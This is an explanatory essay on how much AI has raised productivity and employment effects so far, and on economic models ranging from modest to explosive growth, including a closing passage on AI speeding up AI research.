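Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to Imas, about 70% of their firms use AI, but over 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment in the past three years.

Light use explains much of this. In the same survey, two thirds of top executives used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that American firms are adopting AI quickly but most still use it lightly or not at all.

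An earlier survey shows how limited use of generative AI lowers the average gain. In 2024, 23% of working-age Americans had used it for work in the previous week, and users said it saved them 5 to 6% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, that was about 1.4% of hours, or less than seven minutes a day. Some workers may have used the saved time for longer breaks rather than more work.

Nearly 750 American finance chiefs and other executives reported somewhat larger effects in a survey by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). On average, they said AI had raised their firms' labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected 3% in 2026. The 2025 figure can be consistent with the international survey, because the average would be 1.8% if 80% of firms gained nothing and the other 20% gained 9%.

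In a July interview, Furman also described a split, saying that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it, while most have hardly started. He said some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out what to do with it (冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) similarly describes early signs of benefit at a few large firms outside the technology sector.

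Even the 1.8% may be too high. Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity gains from the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI, and got about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% elsewhere. They think revenue probably hasn't caught up yet. But executives may also overestimate the benefit, as METR's programmers did, and the survey data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

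The typical firm has not invested much in AI. The median firm in the survey had 118 employees, and median planned AI spending for 2026 was $35,000, or roughly $300 per employee. More than 40% of firms had spent nothing in 2025. Their reasons included immature technology and staff who didn't know how to use it.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that the combined capital spending of five companies that sell computing power, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the cash their businesses generate for the first time. Carollo and colleagues found that AI developers' revenue has also grown fast enough to make up a noticeable share of the software industry's output. This revenue and investment show that customers want AI and that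 investors expect much more demand, but they don't show that customers have become more productive.

### American output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that American output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026), then revised the figure to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5% average from 2007 to 2019, but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

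Better technology is only one possible cause of higher total factor productivity (TFP). A restaurant that serves more customers on a busy night, with the same cooks and ovens, produces more per hour without any improvement in how it cooks. Economists at the San Francisco Fed adjust TFP for "utilisation", meaning how intensively people and equipment are used. This adjusted TFP grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In the year to the second quarter it fell by 0.42%, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

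The San Francisco Fed's quarterly figures give a rough breakdown of that year's growth in business output per hour:

| Source of growth, year to the second quarter of 2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and more skilled workers | 0.9 |
| Harder use of people and equipment | 1.5 |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
| **Total growth in output per hour** | **2.0** |

The negative number doesn't mean American technology got worse. Economists can't observe effort directly, so they have to infer it. Their quarterly estimates of adjusted TFP swung from growth at an annual rate of 2.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to a fall of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Errors of that size could easily obscure a contribution of half a point from AI, but not one of five points a year for several years.

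The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the faster growth. Carollo and colleagues conclude that it probably comes mostly from factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, dates its start to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and while AI investment was still small. The increase in job changes and new businesses after the pandemic fits that date better than AI does. Syverson adds that AI may have begun to contribute since then.

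If AI were already important, productivity should have sped up more in industries that use it more. Syverson found such a pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The pattern would be more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity sped up a lot despite little use of AI, but Syverson acknowledges that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit is poor statistical practice.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on Anthropic's data on real conversations. None predicted which industries' productivity growth sped up. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept during 2020 and 2021 did predict the slowdown in its hours worked. As staffing returned to normal, firms could produce the same output in fewer hours without any new technology. But CSIS's industry productivity data end in 2024, so they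 don't cover any effects AI agents have had since.

Erik Brynjolfsson is more hopeful. He estimated in the *Financial Times* in February that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. Revised figures had just removed about 403,000 jobs from the official count, while output still grew strongly at the end of the year. Brynjolfsson sees this as the start of a "harvest phase" in which earlier investment in AI pays off (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

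Brynjolfsson and CSIS are explaining much the same fact, that output has kept growing while hours have hardly grown. If AI is the cause, productivity should keep rising quickly, especially in the industries that use AI most. If firms were only shedding surplus workers, the gains should fade once the surplus is gone. The figures for 2026 fit neither prediction well. Business output per hour barely grew in the first quarter and grew at an annual rate of 1.2% in the second. In the third quarter, nonfarm business output per hour grew at a rate of 4.9%.

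The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a long period of fast productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives 57% based on output per hour but only 21% based on total factor productivity. The model gave similarly mixed results on data ending in 1997, after the last boom had begun. Mixed results in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a similar boom.

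### Spending on data centres is not a gain from using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it to do better work. When a firm builds a data centre, the work of the builders and electricians counts towards GDP whether or not the computers inside prove useful.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much the data-centre building boom has added to American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imports, so the extra spending added little to American output. Rising share prices have also made investors richer and more willing to spend. Together, the building boom and the stock market have raised GDP by about 0.6%, twice the effect of the building alone.

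None of this came from making workers more productive. Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large". In the July interview, he guessed that AI had added a total of about half a percentage point to output per hour since 2019.

Demand on this scale also takes resources from elsewhere. Private investment in everything except data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), describes how AI companies' demand for parts has raised the price of consumer electronics. If the economy is already near full capacity, extra demand can make people and machines work harder for a while. That would raise output per hour but not utilisation-adjusted TFP, and it may explain part of the gap between the two.

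Strong GDP growth during the building boom is therefore weak evidence about whether AI tools work, as a slump afterward would be. Furman estimates that losing both the boom and the stock market gains would reduce growth the following year by about half a percentage point, even if every model kept improving.

### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

Economists have seen a promising technology fail to raise productivity before. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth later sped up, with American output per hour rising by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Fortune (2026) describes the earlier disappointment as a lag.

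Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock developed one explanation, the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a major new technology, firms have to train staff, redesign jobs and write new procedures. This work is an investment, like putting up a building, but standard accounts record only its cost. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity while firms are investing, then grows faster than true productivity later. On a chart, the dip and the recovery look like a J.

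Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. In the first year of an AI project, four of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's processes. In the second year the four still work on the project, but AI has made the other 96 employees 5% more productive. In the third year all 100 make goods again, and each produces 10% more than at the start.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of the redesign work | Growth in measured productivity | Growth in true productivity |
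|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | $10.00 million | none | – | – |
| First | $9.60 million | $0.40 million | −4.0% | 0% |
| Second | $10.08 million | $0.40 million | +5.0% | +4.8% |
| Third | $11.00 million | none | +9.1% | +5.0% |

The redesign work is missing from the measured figures because the firm doesn't sell it. In the first year the accounts show a productivity loss that didn't happen, and in the third they show nearly twice the true gain. Another reason measured TFP is too high in the third year is that the firm now uses procedures that nobody counted as capital.

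Brynjolfsson and Syverson agree on this theory but disagree about where the economy is on the curve. Brynjolfsson thinks the rise has begun, whereas Syverson says it is too early to know. Weak productivity figures are hard to interpret because the theory predicts them whether a boom is close or many years away. Syverson notes that with earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade.

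The J-curve could easily mask the early stages of an ordinary technology boom, but not growth of 30% a year. For a true gain of 3% to go unmeasured, firms would have to put about 3% of their output into work that the accounts miss, which would take roughly one worker in 33. That is possible, but firms that plan to spend $300 per employee on AI are probably not doing it. According to Imas, adjusting for hidden investment in computer hardware and software makes American TFP 15.9% higher than the official figure. If that gap built up over 20 years, it grew by about 0.7 points a year.

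History also gives no reason to expect later gains to be transformative. Syverson finds that earlier booms from major technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Furman expects much the same from AI, with growth in output per hour rising from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. If AI repeats the history of computers, today's weak figures reflect a lag, but the gain that follows will be far too small to meet Karnofsky's definition.

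### Young workers and missing jobs

Employment figures might show AI's effects sooner, because a firm can stop hiring before its revenue changes. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 15 to 16% in the occupations where AI can do the most, relative to occupations where it can do less. Employment of experienced workers in the most affected occupations was fairly stable.

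*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

Both results could have causes other than AI. Imas describes research by Morgan Frank and colleagues, which found that unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that when they compare workers within the same firm at the same time, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024. They also found that exposed occupations are not especially sensitive to interest rates, which makes higher rates a less likely explanation. Imas thinks they will probably turn out to be right about AI, with its effect starting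 in 2024.

If AI caused the decline, it should be larger at firms that adopted AI, but the two main studies disagree about whether it is. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger examined the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. After a firm began advertising for people to introduce generative AI, it employed fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because it hired fewer.

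Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no such effect in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had not changed average earnings or hours, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired as many early-career workers as other workplaces.

The Danish study measures adoption better because it uses a survey of workers and official records instead of inferring adoption from job advertisements. American firms that recruit AI specialists may also be reorganising for other reasons. But the Danish figures run only to the end of 2024, when most people used chatbots and few used agents, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones. The study is strong evidence that early chatbots had little effect on employment, but much weaker evidence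 about the effect of agents in 2026.

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap doesn't show up as layoffs because it comes from people firms never hired.

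The count doesn't show that AI is responsible. It assumes white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace, but many firms had overhired during the pandemic. April 2023 was also only a month after GPT-4's release, when few firms had found much use for it. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large firms and slight increases at small ones.

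Even if AI were responsible for all 1.5 million missing jobs, about 1% of American employment, and now did all the work those people would have done, output per worker would be only about 1% higher in total after several years. The missing jobs would matter a great deal to young people looking for work, but the productivity gain would be far smaller than that of an industrial revolution.

### How strongly small effects count against transformation soon

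Suppose three forecasters each initially give a 25% chance that AI will transform the economy by a certain date, with a different date for each forecaster. All three then learn that AI's effect on national productivity in 2026 is still too small to see clearly. The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Transformation by | Chance of such small effects if it is coming | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | The forecaster's 25% becomes |
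|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 30% | 95% | 0.32 | 10% |
| 2036 | 75% | 95% | 0.79 | 21% |
| 2050 | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 24% |

The first forecaster should change their mind a great deal, because a transformation only three years away would probably be clearer in the data by now. The third has almost no reason to update. A 2036 date is much closer to the third case than the first, since ten years is long enough for slow adoption to speed up. The trials, executive surveys and national figures all reflect how lightly most firms use AI, so the forecasters shouldn't apply a separate ratio for each.

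The 30% is the most debatable number in the table. It should be lower for someone who expects transformation to come from millions of firms gradually adopting AI, because a process that large would be hard to miss three years before its end. Anyone who agrees with Kokotajlo that AI companies may build far more capable systems before the rest of the economy changes should put it much closer to 95%. On that view, weak productivity figures are hardly evidence at all, and strong ones would not have been good evidence for the forecast either.

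The figures also lag behind the latest models. METR's first trial used early-2025 tools, and CSIS's industry productivity data stop in 2024. Firms take time to put a new model to work, so even the statistics for 2026 mostly reflect models much weaker than those that proved the year's famous theorems. This is a reason to raise the 75% in the second row, perhaps to 85%, which would put the forecaster's estimate at 23%.

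Fast growth would be much stronger evidence for transformation than slow growth would be against it. Suppose output per hour has a 40% chance of growing by at least 4% a year in 2027 and 2028 if transformation is coming by 2036, and a 4% chance if it is not. These probabilities are invented too, but 4% growth would be well above the pace of the computer boom. Such growth would multiply the odds of transformation by 10 and raise a 25% forecast to 77%, while its absence would multiply the odds by about 0.6 and lower the forecast to 17%.

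## How automated tasks add up to economic growth

The economic growth we should expect from capable AI depends on how the tasks it speeds up combine into national output. Economists model this in several ways, and the same AI can raise output by less than 1% in one model and produce explosive growth in another.

### Acemoglu's estimate and one ten times larger

The simplest approach uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose firms spend $2 of every $100 in the economy on bookkeeping, and software makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 20 cents less of labour and equipment, and can use what it saved to make something else, so output rises by about 0.2%. In general,

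$$\text{gain in TFP} \approx \text{share of the economy affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

For small changes in an efficient economy, nothing else matters. It makes no difference which industries do the bookkeeping or what they sell.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, used this formula to estimate what AI would add to American TFP in ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs:

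| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066. The last input is labour's share, which the formula includes because AI saves wages but not other production costs. Aghion and Bunel's first three inputs are 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times as large as Acemoglu's, so their estimate is ten times as large.

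Neither estimate comes close to transformative growth. Even if AI could affect every task and firms used it for all of them, Aghion and Bunel's other two inputs would give a productivity gain of 23% over ten years, or about 2.1% a year. Added to ordinary TFP growth of 1% a year, that just reaches the lowest rate that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal would call transformative. Forecasters have to change the model itself to get explosive growth.

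### What newer models change

The 20% is the input that progress has most clearly made outdated. It came from 2023 ratings of what language models could do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure based on what people do with Claude at work. By late 2025 that measure had reached 14% of the economy's tasks, even though it counts assistance at half weight and leaves out tasks with little use. A limit of 20% for the whole decade now looks much too low.

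The 23% came from a study of when computer vision, software that interprets images, would cost less than a worker. Language models have different costs, which have fallen very fast. But the figure may still turn out about right, because firms adopt slowly. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI on only about 10% of the occasions when it could have helped.

Acemoglu's 27% cost saving is the average from two early experiments, one with customer-support agents and one with professional writers. The field trials and company data that Korinek and colleagues use imply savings of roughly 26 to 36%, so Acemoglu's figure is still within the range. An estimate from conversations with Claude implies about 80%, but it comes from tasks that people chose to bring to a chatbot.

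If AI could affect 50% of tasks, which is near the top of the published ratings, and Acemoglu's other inputs stayed the same, the ten-year gain would rise from 0.66% to about 1.7%. Better models alone therefore make little difference in this framework. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also reran the calculation, assuming that AI affects more occupations and affects them more strongly.

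*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, especially through research. This criticism is fair if 0.66% is treated as a forecast of AI's total effect. The figure is much easier to defend as an estimate of what firms save by using AI for existing tasks.

### Why free work might not make an economy rich

Hulten's formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as changes get larger. If half of all work became free, the gain would depend on how well that half could replace the rest. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about $\sigma$% more of it relative to the other. When $\sigma$ is below 1, tasks are complements, and a huge amount of one adds little without more of the others.

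The arithmetic is easiest when $\sigma$ is one half and every task has equal weight. Output is then

$$Y = \frac{1}{\text{average of } 1/y_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. If every $y_i$ is 1, output is 1. Now suppose AI does half the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. For those tasks $1/y_i$ falls to zero, so the average falls to one half and output only doubles. If AI does 90% of the tasks free, output rises tenfold. The other 10% are weak links, and no further improvement in the automated tasks can raise output at all.

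This example keeps the same number of people on the remaining tasks. If the workers whose tasks AI took over move to those remaining tasks, each one gets more labour, and output rises fourfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The table shows how much output rises at other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, workers stay put | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay put | 90% free, workers move |
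|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. In their model, if software became infinitely productive at everything it now does, American GDP would rise by less than 1%, because software accounts for only about 2% of GDP. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by a little under 20%.

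These results also assume that displaced workers do not move to other jobs. If everyone who had done cognitive work switched to non-cognitive work, doubling the labour there, the second gain would be about 48%. That is still modest for an economy where cognitive work is free, but it is more than twice the headline figure. Many lawyers will not become electricians quickly, so the smaller gain is probably a better guide to the first few years and the larger one to later years.

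The choice of 0.3 matters a lot. Jones and Tonetti base it on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which average about 0.3 in one review and reach 0.7 in other studies. In their model, those estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that some published estimates are below one and others above it. All of this evidence comes from machines that could do only some of a worker's tasks, so it may be a poor guide to AI that can do nearly all of them.

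### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also affect what people spend their money on. In the 1960s William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Factories had become far more productive and raised wages, so orchestras had to raise theirs to keep their players. Concerts therefore became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

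Suppose people split their spending equally between things that machines make and things that need people, again with an elasticity of one half.

| Price of machine-made output, relative to the rest | Amount people buy, relative to the rest | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| one quarter | 2 | 33% |
| one hundredth | 10 | 9% |

People buy ten times as much of the cheap machine-made output but spend a much smaller share of their money on it. GDP growth therefore slows towards the growth rate of output that still needs people. This is why Moll and Imas made continued spending on machine-made output a condition for double-digit growth.

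Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of national income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that computing power has increased roughly 100-million-fold since the early 1970s, while the economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

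The comparison is good evidence that one input can improve enormously without transforming an economy. But computers have always needed people to tell them what to do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which computers do very quickly, although somebody still has to choose the matrix. AI agents have begun to make some of the choices of this kind that people used to make.

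### Weak links that disappear over time

Automating a fixed set of tasks gives a one-time gain, which may be large. Growth continues only if machines keep improving at their tasks or keep taking over new ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

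Those estimates rest on an unusual measurement, in which Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and say how far firms had automated each one by a given year. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the guaranteed lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The history therefore supports their forecasts less strongly than the precise percentages imply.

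Jones and Tonetti run their model forward in two ways:

- **Automation continues as before.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate.
- **All machines improve as fast as computers have.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

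The fast version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, well above what the United States has achieved since, so its dates are probably too early even if everything else in it is right. The model's results also depend on what is assumed about the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year, but if machines can do everything, growth accelerates without limit. In the slow version, the two cases look the same for the next 75 years.

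Critics mainly dispute the timing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it forecasts much earlier automation than Jones does. Both objections are consistent with the same theory, because weak links slow growth only while they last.

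### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Jones also helped write *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which combines many of these ideas in one model of the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI and would benefit if people expected AI to be important. Economists including Acemoglu and Moll commented on drafts, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the results.

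The model works in five steps:

1. **Choose what AI can do.** AI can affect only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers. The user sets how many tasks it can affect, how often people use it for them and how much it saves each time.
2. **Add up the savings.** The model starts from Hulten's logic but uses exact formulas with an elasticity of one half, because the approximation fails for large changes.
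3. **Divide the gains.** When AI does a task alone, the wages for that task go to the owners of capital. When it helps a worker, the task stays with the worker. New tasks can replace some of those that people lose.
4. **Add capital.** Automation raises the return on machines, so investors build more of them, though not without limit.
5. **Move the workers.** People who lose cognitive jobs look for other work, and the harder it is to change occupation, the more unemployment rises.

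| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
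| TFP growth that year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, Hulten's formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%, where 0.45 is the cost saving measured in logarithms. The exact calculation gives 2.9%. GDP rises much more than TFP because higher returns lead investors to add nearly 14% more capital.

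Only the extreme scenario is transformative by the TFP standard of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In that scenario, AI does 30% of all work, which is almost half of today's cognitive work. Growth still reaches only half of Davidson's 30% threshold. Workers as a group earn about what they would have without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher because labor in those occupations has become the scarce input.

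The 15% rate also depends on timing. AI's reach and use follow S-shaped curves, which are steepest in 2028 and 2029 in the extreme scenario. Once AI has spread to all cognitive work, TFP can keep rising only through further savings on each task. At the scenario's rate of improvement, Hulten's formula puts that contribution at 3.7 percentage points a year at most, and weak links would reduce it. The scenario therefore describes a burst of growth. Sustaining it would require something the model leaves out, such as robots that can do physical work.

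The effects on GDP and wages depend on capital nearly as much as on the AI. If investors responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% rather than 32% higher than without AI, and the average wage would be 9% lower instead of 10% higher. With unlimited capital at today's return, the GDP gain would be 43%.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one reviewer argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, new ideas do not improve AI, which is partly why faster research adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030.

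The paper also shows how much a growth forecast depends on whether people estimate growth themselves or a model calculates it from their expectations about AI. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was 5.3% growth in 2030. In Karger and colleagues' survey, members of the public forecast growth directly, and their median was under 3% for the late 2040s. The samples and dates differ, but people may well hold views about AI that imply much faster growth than they expect.

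### Growth when machines can replace all labour

The case for explosive growth starts from the assumption that AI can do everything workers do, including physical work. An economy could then double its output by doubling its machines, without needing more workers.

Full replacement does not produce explosive growth by itself. In the earlier example of an economy run entirely by machines, investing a quarter of output gave growth of only 3.3%, because each dollar of machines produced 33 cents a year. The explosive case also requires machine labour to become cheap. Suppose a third of costs in that economy go on physical equipment and two thirds on machines that do what workers used to do. With an elasticity of one half, the cost of producing a unit of output, compared with its starting level, is

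$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{c}\right)^2$$

where $c$ is the price of machine labour compared with its starting price. If that price falls to an eighth, output becomes about three times cheaper to produce and growth rises to 21% a year. If machine labour becomes free, growth reaches 70%.

Equipment is still a weak link in this example, since it limits output even when machine labour is free. But an economy can build more equipment, whereas it can't quickly produce more people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the same change, with physical capital replacing human thought as the main limit on growth. How much any remaining bottleneck matters therefore depends mainly on whether machines can make more of it. Machines can build factories and power stations, but they can't make more land or shorten a clinical trial in which doctors have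 to observe patients for five years.

Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add Davidson's feedback loop between output and ideas. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace labour, but that high confidence is not yet justified. They think regulation, physical bottlenecks or slow automation could prevent it. Trammell and Korinek (2021), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, survey growth models whose results range from stagnation to explosive growth, depending largely on whether human labour remains a bottleneck.

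*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises a model by Korinek and Suh, shows what that condition means for tasks. In the model, each task has a level of complexity, and the highest level AI can handle rises steadily. If human work has a maximum complexity, AI eventually passes it and can do every task. If there are always harder tasks worth paying people to do, full automation never arrives. In the first case, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so they are a misleading signal.

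### Observations that could separate the models

Progress on tests since 2022 fits all of these models, because every one of them takes AI's abilities as an input. Evidence about how people use AI is more helpful. The formulas in Korinek and colleagues' paper imply the following path for each scenario:

| | Mid-2026 | Start of 2028, modest | Start of 2028, substantial | Start of 2028, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
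| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Total TFP gain from AI so far, roughly | 0.3 to 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

A total gain of 0.3 to 0.4% is too small to see in national statistics, so the weak productivity data of 2026 cannot rule out any of the scenarios. Even in early 2028, the modest and substantial scenarios will differ by only half a percentage point of TFP, but their shares of work done with AI will differ by almost a factor of two, which good surveys could detect. In Axios's *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said the next year or two should show how quickly abilities, use and productivity gains are growing.

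Those figures could show which scenario is closest, but not whether growth will later explode. That depends more on the tasks AI still fails at than on the ones it does best. In a weak-link economy, proving another famous theorem adds very little to output, while the first model that can do the last two unautomated tasks of a ten-task job could add a great deal. Average benchmark scores don't capture this difference because they can rise while AI still fails at the hardest tasks.

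A better test would follow the same complete jobs through several generations of models and record which parts still need a person. Full replacement would become much more likely if each new model could do half of the work the previous one could not, and people stopped finding new parts of the job to take on. Repeated failure at the same parts, such as judging whether a client will accept a design, would support Jones and Tonetti's slower forecasts. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to this test, but its projects are single assignments, and language models' scores on them don't show whether robots can do physical work such as rewiring a house.

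Income data could eventually help too, and labour's share of income is more informative than AI's. Labour's share stays well above zero if people remain essential and falls towards zero if they do not. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, AI's share eventually falls towards zero whether AI remains a tool or replaces people entirely, because in both cases something else becomes the scarce input. Axios reports that labour's share reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. Its long decline began well before language models, so a further fall of a point or two would be weak evidence about AI, but a fall of 15 points by 2030, as in the extreme scenario, would be very hard to explain without AI.

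## AI that speeds up AI research

In the Anthropic Institute's model, new ideas do not improve AI. If they did, strength in one narrow field could matter far more than that field's share of the economy would imply. Language models are at their best in programming and mathematics, which make up much of the work of building better models. An AI system that did this work well might produce successors that could do what employers still need people for, such as judging a design, learning the habits of a workplace or wiring a house.

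Patel's dates depend on AI speeding up AI research, which Kokotajlo expects to barely show up in national statistics at first. The few companies that build the leading models could double the speed of their research without noticeably changing GDP, so the evidence has to come from inside those companies.

### When the loop speeds up

As AI improves, it does more research, which improves AI further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

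A standard model of research puts the two forces into one formula. If $A$ is the level of AI technology and $R$ is research effort, technology grows at the rate

$$g = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the returns to extra effort, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

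Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling $A$ doubles the research those chips can do. Then $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and $g$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. In this table, the first doubling of $A$ always takes a year.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
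|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | under 5 years |
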